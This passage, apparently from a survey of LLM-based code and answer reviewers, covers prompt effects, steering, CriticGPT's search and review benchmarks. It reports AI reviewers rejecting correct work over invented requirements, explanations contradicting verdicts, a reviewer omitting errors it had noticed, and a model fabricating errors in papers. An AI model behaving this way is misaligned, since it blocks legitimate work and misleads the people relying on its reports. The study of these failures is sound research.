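Jin and Chen tested how prompts affect reviewers by having five models review the same programs under three different prompts. The models reviewed a correct program and a buggy one for each of more than 700 short Python tasks from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. The first prompt asked only for a yes-or-no verdict, the second also asked for a short explanation, and the third and longest told the model to explain any "no" and then supply corrected code.

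### Asking for explanations and fixes

On MBPP, the largest benchmark, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs and rejected 184 correct ones when it gave only a verdict. When it also had to explain its verdict, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected about 380 correct ones, roughly ten more false rejections for each extra bug caught. Asking it to propose a fix as well raised false rejections to 451, although there were almost no bugs left to catch.

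The table gives the results for all five models on MBPP. In each cell, the first figure is the share of buggy programs accepted and the second is the share of correct programs rejected.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% / 36% | 0% / 74% | about 0% / 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10% / 35% | 11% / 35% | 8% / 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% / 59% | 7% / 56% | 5% / 62% |
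| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% / 75% | 0.4% / 92% | 2% / 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 5% / 61% | 7% / 48% | 4% / 74% |

Asking for an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter but hardly affected Gemini or Claude on this benchmark. It made Mistral more lenient, with false rejections on HumanEval falling from 36% to 31% and false acceptances rising from 7% to 15%. The request for a fix had a more consistent effect. On all three benchmarks, all five models rejected more correct programs under the longest prompt than under the shortest.

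Every prompt asked for the verdict first, so the models decided before writing their explanations. Just being asked to explain changed their verdicts. Mahmud's hardware tests found that a different change, asking for the reason before the verdict, raised accuracy.

The models are all old now, and current ones may reject correct code far less often. Some of the rejections counted as false may be fair, because, as Jin and Chen acknowledge, a benchmark's correct program can reflect just one of several valid readings of a short requirement.

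### What the models objected to

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason the model gave.

| Reason | Share | What the model claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The code breaks a rule that nobody stated |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | The code is off by one or mishandles a limit |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The code violates the model's mistaken reading of the task |

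The models often gave no input that would trigger the logic error they claimed to find. A pipeline that demands a concrete failing input, as described earlier, would probably show that many of these claims are unfounded. Complaints about style, speed and numerical precision were rare, perhaps because the prompts asked only whether the code met the requirement. Reviewers given broader instructions may well nitpick more.

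Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check whether reviewers' explanations contradicted their verdicts. They found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own reviews, and in 93% of them it had rejected code that its explanation supported. Gemini's reviews had 147, and in 88% of them it had accepted code while describing a defect, much like the reviewers that passed Django patches despite noticing defects in them.

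When models correctly rejected code under the longest prompt, their explanations described the symptom correctly at least 91% of the time, but the type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time. The symptom is easier to get right, since "wrong output" describes most bugs. The test for bug type may also be too strict. In one example, a loop that counts digits stops at 12 instead of 0. The model pointed to the faulty condition but called it missing logic, while the benchmark labelled it a misused value, so the review was marked wrong on bug type even though a developer could have used it to fix the bug.

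### Running the reviewer's own fix

A reviewer that supplies a fix also supplies a way to check its objection. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the fixed one on the benchmark's tests and on further tests written by GPT-4o. It applies only when the reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix, and it handles four outcomes:

- If both programs pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to "accept".
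- If the original passes and the fix fails, the reviewer has broken working code, and the filter also changes the verdict to "accept".
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the reviewer again, up to twice, showing it the failed tests. If that settles nothing, the original verdict stands.

Suppose a reviewer rejects a correct version of `can_delete` because a document might have no owner, and adds a guard for that case. The guard doesn't change any output, so the filter would accept the original.

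The filter cut the five models' average false rejection rate from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. False acceptances usually rose by less than 3 percentage points. They could not fall much, because the filter never re-examines programs the reviewer accepted.

These figures are too optimistic for ordinary use. The benchmark's tests separate correct programs from incorrect ones, so anyone who has them could run them on the original program and skip the review. A team without such tests would have to rely on tests written by a model. If one of those tests is wrong, it can fail a correct program and pass a "fix" that makes the same mistake, and the filter would then keep the false rejection.

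### Instructions to be strict or lenient

Mazaheri and Mazaheri tried changing strictness directly. Their models judged step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and gave their verdicts without reasoning first. The researchers added one sentence telling the models that such solutions rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers get more criticism for false alarms than for misses.

An instruction to be lenient lowered false alarms by 13.9 percentage points for Ministral 3 14B and 4.1 points for Qwen3.6 27B. For Qwen3.6 35B, the 1.8-point fall could have been chance, although an instruction to be strict raised its false alarms by 12.3 points. Two Gemma 4 models hardly responded to any instruction, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri left them out of the main analysis. A team that tells its reviewer to "be less picky" therefore needs to measure whether the instruction changed anything.

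### An earlier repair in the context

The main experiment kept the review request identical and changed what came before it. In one condition, the context held an exchange in which the model audited a different solution and wrote a corrected version. In the control condition, the context held an exchange of the same length in which the model restated a problem in its own words.

The earlier audit and repair lowered false alarms in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings, by 2.8 to 11.5 points. For Qwen3.6 35B, it had a larger effect than the explicit instruction to be lenient. It included no request for leniency, so a pipeline could make a reviewer more lenient by accident if one model reviews and repairs several pieces of work in a single session. The result may not hold for every model, since one of the excluded Gemma models became slightly stricter.

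The criterion moved toward leniency in all 15 combinations, and the shift remained significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. None of the changes in *d′* was significant, but 13 were slightly positive and the test for *d′* is less sensitive than the test for the criterion, so a small improvement is still possible.

Ministral's false alarms fell by a further 4 to 6 points when the earlier solution contained a real error, although one might expect finding an error to make a model more likely to report others. The two Qwen models showed no consistent difference, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri do not claim to know the mechanism.

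Reviewers can become stricter when told that they will have to repair a solution only if they report an error. Qwen3.6 27B's false-alarm rate was about 3 points higher under this condition than when it was told that it would have to repair the solution regardless. If the model had been avoiding work, it would have reported fewer errors. Jin and Chen's longest prompt, which asked for a fix only after a "no", also made reviewers stricter.

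### Whether the lost objections were worth having

One of the two researchers checked 50 of Ministral's false alarms by hand and found that 41 of the objections were wrong. In one of these, Ministral confirmed that 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 was correct and then objected to the units. Of the other nine, eight were defensible on a stricter reading, and one was probably due to an error in the benchmark's label. All 21 objections to arithmetic or algebra were wrong, and those two kinds of objection accounted for 97% of the reduction from the earlier repair. The evidence is limited because it comes from one checker and one model, but the context seems to have removed mostly worthless objections.

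Switching reasoning on made a much bigger difference, cutting both Qwen models' false alarm rates to about 6%. Without reasoning, the models caught about 90% of the faulty solutions. If greater leniency alone explained the improvement, that share would have dropped to about 76% for one model and 68% for the other. This seems unlikely on mathematics, where reasoning usually helps, so at least part of the gain probably comes from better telling correct solutions from faulty ones. Reasoning also made the outputs about 18 times as long. Even with reasoning on, including an earlier repair in the context lowered the remaining false alarms by about a fifth.

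### Longer prompts at similar accuracy

Current models also become stricter when the prompt is more detailed. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judge answers to 600 very hard questions. The judges could see the correct answer, so they only had to decide whether each answer matched it. Each model judged every answer at two levels of reasoning effort, giving about 12,000 verdicts per prompt. The error counts below are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

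| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instruction | 96.6% | 330 | 76 |
| More instruction, four examples | 96.8% | 283 | 103 |
| Detailed rules, a procedure and more examples | 96.0% | 249 | 226 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 81% to 52%. The judge rejected three times as many right answers as before, a change that a team tracking only accuracy would miss.

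The extra strictness helped on some answers and hurt on others. On the 47 answers that divided the judges most, the longest prompt removed 68 wrong acceptances and added 25 wrong rejections. On another 124, where nearly all judges agreed, it removed only 13 wrong acceptances and added 125 wrong rejections. The second result is less certain because the labels for those answers came from the judges' own majority, so a strict judge that was right when the majority was wrong would have been counted as wrong.

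Lowering reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency when models compared answers with a known solution. This need not conflict with the Django study, in which reviewers caught more bad patches at higher effort, because reviewing a patch takes much more investigation.

A prompt can also change which kinds of objections a reviewer raises, so fewer objections do not always mean higher precision. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) counted false objections to papers with no planted errors. On machine-learning papers, a structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's objections from 131 to 69 and the clearly false ones from 12 to 9. The share that were false rose from 9% to 13% because most of the objections that disappeared were general remarks, which are rarely wrong. On astrophysics papers, the same prompt lowered GPT-5.5's false share from 8.7% to 3.4% but raised Claude's from 1.0% to 5.2%.

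### Examples that mostly accept

Many prompts include a few worked examples with verdicts. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the mix of verdicts matters. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether answers to questions about videos matched reference answers. Its prompt included four examples, and one, two or three of them were acceptances. The answers being judged stayed the same, and people had labeled 200 from each of two datasets.

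| Acceptances among the four examples | Judge accepts, NExT-QA (people: 56.5%) | Judge accepts, MSVD-QA (people: 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58% | 64% |
| Two (two sets of examples) | 55–56% | 62–66% |
| Three | 86% | 83% |

The judge's acceptance rate rose to 20 to 30 points above the human rate when most of the examples were acceptances, but did not fall below the human rate when most were rejections. On NExT-QA, the judge made 66 wrong acceptances and 7 wrong rejections with the mostly accepted examples, and 33 wrong acceptances and 30 wrong rejections with the mostly rejected ones.

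Ahmad and colleagues suggest, though they did not measure it directly, that the judge is already biased toward acceptance, so accepting examples strengthen that bias while rejecting ones only offset it. They tested only one set of examples for each skew, and the accepting set also had a different mix of question types, so the asymmetry needs to be replicated with more sets and a stronger judge. Balancing the verdicts among a prompt's examples takes little effort in any case. Prompt writers often choose good work as their examples, as in the study of feedback on student programs.

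### Steering the model's internal state

An experimenter with access to a model's internals can change its strictness without changing the prompt. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* with models that check mathematical solutions one step at a time, usually writing a paragraph on each step. They averaged the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally, just before paragraphs that wrongly accepted a faulty step and, separately, just before paragraphs that rightly rejected one. The difference between the two averages gave a direction for strictness. Adding it to the hidden state before every paragraph made the model stricter, and adding a similar direction built from correct solutions made it more lenient.

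Applying this everywhere only exchanged one kind of error for the other. Zhou and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict from the hidden state whether the whole solution was correct. They pushed the model toward leniency when the classifier predicted a correct solution and toward strictness when it did not. They did this only at paragraphs where the hidden state pointed the wrong way. This raised a score that combines the share of correct solutions accepted with the share of errors located. With Qwen3 1.7B, it beat a vote over several reviews by 3.7 points and used a quarter of the computation.

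The selective version works because the hidden state contains evidence about correctness that the model's verdict does not fully reflect. A team that can access its reviewer only through a company's API cannot use this method.

### CriticGPT's search

In an early attempt to make the tradeoff adjustable, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques of code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and then rated critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

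A CriticGPT critique quotes passages from the code and comments on each. The more passages it quoted, the more likely it was to catch a given bug, and the more likely it was to include an invented problem or a nitpick. Force Sampling Beam Search lets the operator choose how far to go:

1. The search adds the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a passage and criticise it. It samples four versions of the critique.
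2. The reward model scores all four, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search removes the ending from each of these, adds the opening marker again, and samples four continuations of each. The critic now has to find something else to criticise.
4. The scoring and sampling continue until there have been four rounds. The first gives 4 critiques and the other three give 8 each, for a total of 28.
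5. From all 28, the search picks the critique with the highest value of

   reward score + *m* × number of quoted passages.

The operator sets *m*, the amount added to a critique's reward score for each passage it quotes. Suppose a short critique quotes two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while a long one quotes five and has a reward score of 0.4. With *m* at 0.1, the short critique has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. With *m* at 0.3, the long one does, 1.9 to 1.6. Raising *m* favors critiques that quote more passages, so it tends to reduce missed bugs and increase invented ones, without retraining. The four settings in the study produced critiques that quoted an average of two, three, four and five passages.

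McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting was best. CriticGPT was meant to help people rate ChatGPT's answers for training, and comparing the settings properly would have meant collecting a separate set of training data for each. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) does note that trainers sometimes labeled answers wrongly after seeing an invented bug.

The search adjusts the balance between thoroughness and accuracy, within limits set by the critic and the reward model. Two other changes improved the tradeoff itself. Without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and higher recall on naturally occurring bugs than a version of ChatGPT with similar training effort. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments, also achieved a better combination of thoroughness and accuracy than the model alone did at any setting. All the main test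 programs contained a known bug, so the study does not show how often CriticGPT would object to correct code.

### Which changes improved discrimination

Where an experiment reports errors on both sound and flawed work, *d′* can be calculated before and after the change.

| Change | Reviewer and task | *d′* before | *d′* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation and a fix | Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 1.3 | 1.3 |
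| Ask for an explanation and a fix | Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Leave an earlier audit and repair in the context | Ministral 3 14B, mathematics | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Use examples that mostly accept | Llama 3.1 8B, NExT-QA | 0.4–0.9 with other examples | 0.8 |
| Run the reviewer's fix | Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Run the reviewer's fix | Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The requests for explanations and fixes, the earlier repair and the skewed examples mainly moved the reviewers' threshold for objecting. GPT-4o's *d′* is harder to estimate because the model accepted no buggy programs under the longer prompts, but on HumanEval it seems to have fallen from about 2.6 to 2.1 when the prompt asked for a fix. Uniform steering and changes to *m* in CriticGPT's search also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Detailed prompts had much the same effect on judges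 of answers, except perhaps on the most disputed answers.

Discrimination improved when a change added evidence or made better use of it. Such changes included running the code, training on known bugs, having a person delete bad comments, and steering the reviewer with a separate estimate of correctness. Reasoning probably helps in the same way, and wider context may too. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that the code reviewer OpenAI built after CriticGPT did significantly better with the whole repository than with only the changed lines.

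Making a reviewer more lenient can still help when it starts out too strict. Ministral objected to 69% of correct solutions. With an earlier repair in its context, it objected to about 63% and caught only 1.2 points fewer of the faulty ones, so its balanced accuracy rose by 2.6 points. The same shift toward leniency brought no measurable gain for the two Qwen models when they reasoned before answering and already raised few false alarms.

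## Benchmarks built from real pull requests

Many of the experiments so far used short programs or planted bugs. Benchmarks built from repository history test whether the reviewer finds the defects that people found in real pull requests. These changes are larger and their defects more varied, but the evaluator usually knows only some of the defects in each one.

### From history to a review task

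Some benchmarks start from the comments that human reviewers left. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built c-CRAB, described in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, by turning each comment into a test that fails on the submitted code and passes once the code's author has addressed the comment. A coding agent then revises the submitted code using only the model reviewer's comments. If the revised code passes the test, the reviewer gets credit for raising the same concern as the human. Zhang and colleagues kept a comment only if the coding agent could pass the test when given the human's wording, so human reviewers score 100% by construction. This filter left 234 of 1,313 comments, from 184 pull requests.

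The tests can be narrow. In one change to the analytics tool PostHog, a human objected to a text field's 200-character limit and asked for a field with no limit. Claude Code also objected to the limit but suggested raising it to 400. The test checks for the unlimited field in the source, so Claude Code got no credit. This test is among the 82% that inspect the code's text or structure instead of its behaviour.

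*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a model to extract the changes that reviewers asked for in 1,000 pull requests to Python projects. Reviewers requested no changes in some of these, so the benchmark can also measure how often a model reviewer objects to apparently sound work. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCR-Bench, which has 2,269 review tasks in five languages and follows a pull request through several rounds of comments and revisions. The model has to report the defects and label each as new, still open, resolved or reintroduced.

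Other benchmarks start from bugs. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) took issues from SWE-bench, the larger collection behind SWE-bench Verified, and traced each bug back to the pull request that introduced it. It kept bugs that came from a single pull request and that a model judged careful review could have prevented. The resulting 584 tasks each contain one known bug, and 174 of them form a verified subset.

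Yang and colleagues' benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two large repositories at one company. About half of the open-source bugs were caught in review, and the rest were found after merging. The agent can explore the repository as it stood at the time, but it cannot see the later history and is not told that the change contains a bug. It writes a list of findings, ordered by severity.

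### How many known bugs the agents find

Yang and colleagues score each agent by recall within the top *k* comments, which is the share of tasks in which the known bug is among the agent's first *k* findings. The table averages the results for bugs caught before and after merging.

| Model | First finding | Top three | Top five | Top ten | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 47% | 48% | 48% | 2.3 |
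| GPT-5.6-sol | 37% | 54% | 57% | 59% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 55% | 58% | 60% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 63% | 72% | 77% | 6.3 |

Opus 5, the best of the ten models tested, named 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments. Opus 4.6, about five months older, named 47.7%. Part of the gap arises because Opus 5 writes more comments. Opus 4.6 averaged 2.3 per review, so it seldom had a fourth or fifth to score. When only the first comment is scored, the gap is 6 points instead of 24.

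The agents rank their findings well. Across models, 89% of the bugs they found were in their top three comments, so a team that shows developers only those three would lose few bugs. It would lose more with Opus 5, whose top three comments contain about 82% of the bugs in its top ten.

This ranking ability makes it fairly safe to ask for more findings. The default prompt told agents to report only important findings, so Yang and colleagues also tried one that asked for a comprehensive list ranked by severity. With this prompt, the share of bugs that Opus 4.8 found within its top five comments rose by 5.8 percentage points, at 1.1 times the cost. GPT-5.6-sol gained 5.3 points and cost slightly less. Setups with several agents, tested on GPT-5.6-sol, gained only 2.8 points on average and cost 3.7 times as much. Opus 5 wrote 60% more findings with the comprehensive prompt but found no more bugs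 within its top five.

CRBugBench measures recall, not precision, so an invented defect doesn't lower the agent's score unless it pushes the known bug below the cut-off. The comprehensive prompt added about two findings to each Opus 4.8 review, which could be real bugs, nitpicks or hallucinated objections. CRBugBench therefore cannot show whether the prompt made Opus 4.8 better at telling real defects from imagined ones or only lowered its threshold for reporting a defect.

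### What the agents miss

Opus 5 found 80% of the bugs that people had caught in review but only 64% of those that had escaped it. Results were worse on the company's own code, by up to 25.5% among the four models tested there. Only 23% of the company's bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% of the open-source ones. Finding the rest required knowing other files or the project, or running the code. This difference in visibility explains about a fifth of the drop. Some of the remainder may be because the models could have seen the open-source projects in training, but not the company's code.

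Agents using six leading models opened the file containing the bug 96% of the time and reported something about that file 80% of the time, but they identified the bug only 56% of the time.

The text around the code sometimes misled the models. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, and every model approved the change. The comment and description resemble the false assurances in Liu and Gao's experiment, except that they came from the change's own author. In another task, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

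Human reviewers and agents missed different bugs. Yang and colleagues report that people alone caught 50% of the open-source bugs, Opus 5 alone caught 71.9%, and together they would have caught 82.1%. The human figure is 50% by design, because half of the benchmark's bugs are ones that reviewers caught. Opus 5 found 64% of the bugs that reviewers missed, and the combined figure adds these to the ones reviewers caught. This calculation assumes that people would still catch the same bugs with the agent's comments in front of them, and it leaves out bugs that nobody ever noticed.

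People did relatively better on maintainability problems, while agents did relatively better on severe bugs and reliability failures.

### Does looking again add noise?

CR-Bench and its successor, CR-Bench-v2, reached opposite conclusions about what happens when a reviewer searches again for bugs it missed. Both compared a single-shot reviewer, which reads the change once, with a Reflexion reviewer, which sees its own first review and is repeatedly asked to find what it overlooked. The Reflexion prompt included an instruction to keep any doubtful finding.

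A judge model sorted the comments into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise. The usefulness rate, *U*, is the share of comments in the first two groups. The signal-to-noise ratio is the number of useful comments divided by the number of noise comments. It equals *U* / (1 − *U*), so it adds no information beyond the usefulness rate.

The table gives the results on the 174 verified tasks for the two models that appear in both papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge throughout.

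| Reviewer | Bugs found, v1 | Useful, v1 | Signal-to-noise, v1 | Bugs found, v2 | Useful, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single-shot | 27% | 84% | 5.1 | 26% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 33% | 66% | 1.9 | 32% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini, single-shot | 18% | 74% | 2.9 | 21% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 28% | 48% | 0.9 | 28% | 79% |

In the first version, the paper's formulas imply that Reflexion found about 10 more bugs with GPT-5.2 but added about 160 noise comments. With GPT-5-mini, it found about 16 more bugs and added about 550 noise comments. Pereira and colleagues concluded that trying to find every hidden issue lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. In the second version, Reflexion found about as many bugs as before, but its comments were more useful than the single-shot reviewer's.

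A change to the judge's prompt does not seem to explain Reflexion's lead over single-shot review. The second version had the judge label a comment as noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful, and otherwise as valid. This should have raised usefulness for every reviewer, but the single-shot scores hardly moved. Pereira and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt without that instruction on the GPT-5.2 comments. With that prompt, Claude rated 51% of the Reflexion comments useful and 38% of the single-shot ones, and the other two judges also rated Reflexion higher.

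The reviews probably changed between the two papers. The first paper's figures imply about 1,120 Reflexion comments from GPT-5.2, while the second paper reports about 1,600. The instructions for the second look may also have differed. The main instruction printed in the first paper breaks off mid-sentence. In the second, it continues with kinds of failure to look for and a warning not to repeat earlier findings. If the first experiment ran with the incomplete instruction, the reviewers may have made weak or repeated comments as a result, but the missing text could also be a printing error. The second paper does not discuss the earlier result, and neither experiment isolates the cause.

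Neither result settles whether a second look adds noise in general. The evidence that it finds more bugs is stronger, since detection rose in the second version for all four models under all three judges. The increase was statistically significant in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but in none of the three for GPT-5.2.

### Useful comments that miss the bug

CR-Bench-v2 also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. Averaged over the three judges, 78.0% of its comments were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The single-shot GPT-5-mini reviewer had a lower usefulness rate, 69.0%, but found 23.4% of the bugs.

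The usefulness score covers only the comments a reviewer writes, so missed bugs do not lower it. A reviewer that made one correct remark about a variable name in every pull request would score 100%. A team that judges a tool only by whether its comments seem sensible could therefore keep using it even if it misses most bugs.

The three judges disagreed far more about Gemini Code Assist's usefulness (58% to 98%) than about its detection rate (7.5% to 8.6%), as they did for the GPT-5-mini reviewer described earlier. With Claude as the judge, switching to the stricter prompt cut the single-shot GPT-5.2 reviewer's usefulness by more than half but barely changed its detection rate.

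The best reviewers in CR-Bench-v2 found only about a third of the bugs, far fewer than the best agent in CRBugBench. All of them except Gemini Code Assist, whose workings Google does not disclose, were given only the changed lines and no tools. They also ran on models that are now superseded.

### Precision against human comments

Zheng and colleagues report that seven models had precision between 46% and 63% on MCR-Bench, and recall between 34% and 63%. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 62% and a recall of 56%. All seven are older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so current models may do better.

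These figures could be too high or too low. The human comments don't list every defect, which lowers measured precision. But the models could read the earlier discussion, so in later rounds they could repeat a person's complaint, which is easier than finding the defect.

Zheng and colleagues had four programmers sort the models' false findings by cause. The largest group, 32.5%, were defects the author had already fixed. In 27.8%, the model presented a suggestion or a speculative concern as a defect, and in 22.4% it did not know the project's conventions. In another 12.1%, it overlooked the language versions the project had to support. Reports of already-fixed defects are especially likely when a pipeline sends a revised change back to its reviewer, because the old comments are still in the context.

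On c-CRAB, four review tools (Claude Code, Codex, Devin and the open-source PR-Agent) each passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests. Together they passed 41.5%. These results are for the early 2026 versions of the tools.

A tool can score low here and still write useful comments. Zhang and colleagues read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 77 of them (84%) useful. Most were about something the human reviewer had not mentioned. The sample is small, and "useful" again included any valid suggestion, however minor.

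### Do model reviewers nitpick and miss what matters?

People complain that model reviewers nitpick and miss substance, and the benchmarks support the second claim. Even Opus 5 left 28% of confirmed open-source bugs out of its top five comments, and reviewers that saw only the changed lines missed two thirds or more. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, is one of the models that approved many wrong Django patches.

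The other claim, that the models favour trivia, has less support, because the models generally found a larger share of the severe defects than of the less severe ones. In CRBugBench, the odds that an agent would find a bug were about 1.9 times as high for severe bugs as for less severe ones, after adjustment for other differences. In CR-Bench-v2, GPT-5.2 with Reflexion found 46% of the high-severity bugs and 27% of the medium ones, although two smaller models showed no clear difference. The seven models in MCR-Bench found an average of 52% of major defects and 41% of trivial ones.

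The types of comment the tools make don't fit the complaint either. On c-CRAB, the tools commented much less often than people did on documentation, maintainability and design, and more often on testing and robustness (handling unusual inputs and edge cases). Zeng and colleagues likewise found that review tools were better at detecting functional errors than problems such as outdated documentation. Human reviewers also raise many small points, and in MCR-Bench 47% of the defects they raised were trivial or minor.

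Comments on robustness can still waste time. For example, the warning that a document without an owner would crash `can_delete` is false. A developer who works through many such warnings may well call the reviewer picky, even though the problem is hallucinated objections, not nitpicks.

The benchmarks don't measure how much of a reviewer's output is trivial. CR-Bench counts a true nitpick as a valid suggestion, so its usefulness rate may include many nitpicks. Only MCR-Bench comes close to counting trivial findings. If GPT-5.2 had the average mix of false findings, about a tenth of everything it reported would be a suggestion or a speculative concern presented as a defect. The prompts also reduced nitpicks, since CR-Bench's instructions excluded style and CRBugBench's default prompt was limited to important findings. A reviewer with looser instructions could behave quite differently.

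Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study of expert developers that gives the complaint some support. Developers who had model-written reviews found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. This is compatible with the results on severity, because small defects far outnumber critical ones in most code. A reviewer can be better at finding serious bugs and still fill most of its review with minor ones.

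## Long artefacts and large changes

Review agents find fewer bugs in large changes than in small ones. Yang and colleagues measured this on CRBugBench with a logistic regression, which estimates how one feature of a task affects the odds of catching the known bug, holding the other features constant. The odds are the chance of catching the bug divided by the chance of missing it.

| Feature of the task | Odds multiplied by |
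|---|---|
| Change larger by one standard deviation (in the logarithm of changed lines) | 0.591 |
| More kinds of change mixed together, such as source code, tests and configuration | 0.795 |
| Pull request fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.521 |
| Bug visible in the changed lines | 2.621 |

An agent with a 60% chance of catching a bug in one change has about a 47% chance in a change one standard deviation larger, and about a 34% chance in a change two standard deviations larger. The size of the repository had no significant effect once the regression accounted for the size of the change.

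Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a much steeper fall. They compared five models on 150 changes, and F1 for one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, was 15 times lower on the largest changes than on the smallest.

| Lines in the diff | Items | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92 | 0.66 |
| 10–50 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 50–150 | 34 | 0.07 |
| 150–600 | 14 | 0.04 |

Two of the bands hold very few items, but a bigger problem is that the table mostly compares planted bugs with real ones. Of the 150 changes, 100 have planted bugs, and none of these is longer than 40 lines. The other 50 are real bug-fix pull requests, and all but two of them are in the upper two bands. Among the real changes, F1 falls only from 0.07 to 0.04.

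Those low scores may reflect the answer key more than the reviewer's ability. In the key, every line that a fix removed or changed counts as the location of a bug, although the real changes also include reformatting and refactoring. On another benchmark, with 50 real pull requests and comments selected by people, Haiku had an F1 of 0.36.

### Why size alone may not be the cause

Large changes probably contain harder bugs. The regression adjusts for whether a bug is visible in the changed lines, but only as a yes-or-no label, and two bugs labelled "not visible" can differ greatly in difficulty.

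Large changes also contain more bugs, and CRBugBench counts only one known bug per task. Suppose a reviewer reports three bugs per change. If the change has three, the reviewer always reports the known one. If it has ten and the reviewer picks among them at random, it reports the known one only 30% of the time, even though it is just as good at recognising each bug.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers stop early. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a model plant one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities in files of similar length, then told five models, including the one that had planted them, to list them all. In C, Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the vulnerabilities when there was one per file, but 46% when there were nine. It therefore found more per file, about four instead of one, but its findings grew more slowly than the number of flaws. In Python, its recall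 rose slightly, from 51% to 59%. These are older models, and measured recall would also fall if the planting model sometimes failed to insert all nine flaws.

A reviewer can also notice a flaw and leave it out of its report. The paper reviewer in *ProReviewer* (2026) caught 27% of the errors deliberately inserted into 115 papers, and it noted some of the others in its working log but left them out of the final review. The prompt may also limit how many issues a reviewer reports. The prompt in *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) specified four to six issues per pull request, regardless of size.

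Dependence on distant code is a separate difficulty. The large effect of visibility in the regression suggests this, as does *WitnessGym* (2026), in which agents had to write a test that exposes a bug. Among bugs of the same type (a reversed condition), an agent using GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases when the execution context was short and 52% when it was long. A longer context meant more intermediate states and dependencies to reconstruct, rather than more irrelevant text to read.

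### When the flawed text never reaches the reviewer

Agents opened the right file 96% of the time on CRBugBench, so failure to open it explains few of the misses. Opus 5 reported something about that file in 92% of its reviews and identified the bug in 75%.

Missing text can be a bigger problem with long documents. Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models*, planted inconsistencies in pairs of software design documents. GPT-4o found 96% of them in documents of up to 500 Japanese characters, 89% at 4,000–5,000 characters and only 33% at 6,000–7,000. But the model first had to convert the documents' tables into another format and sometimes dropped information, so some inconsistencies may have been lost before the review began.

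Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) report an even sharper drop in *When Auditors Fabricate*. They planted three errors in each of 60 academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 18 of 30 in two small batches but only 4 of 144 in six large ones, where it reported invented errors such as "telepathic squirrel" instead. The large batches held eight papers each, but the model had found 15 of 21 errors in a small batch of seven, so one extra paper is unlikely to explain the drop. The prompts gave web addresses instead of the papers' text, so the model may have failed to fetch the papers and made up its findings. None of the phrases it quoted in the invented errors appears in any of the papers, so a text search would have exposed them.

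### Padding the text around a fixed defect

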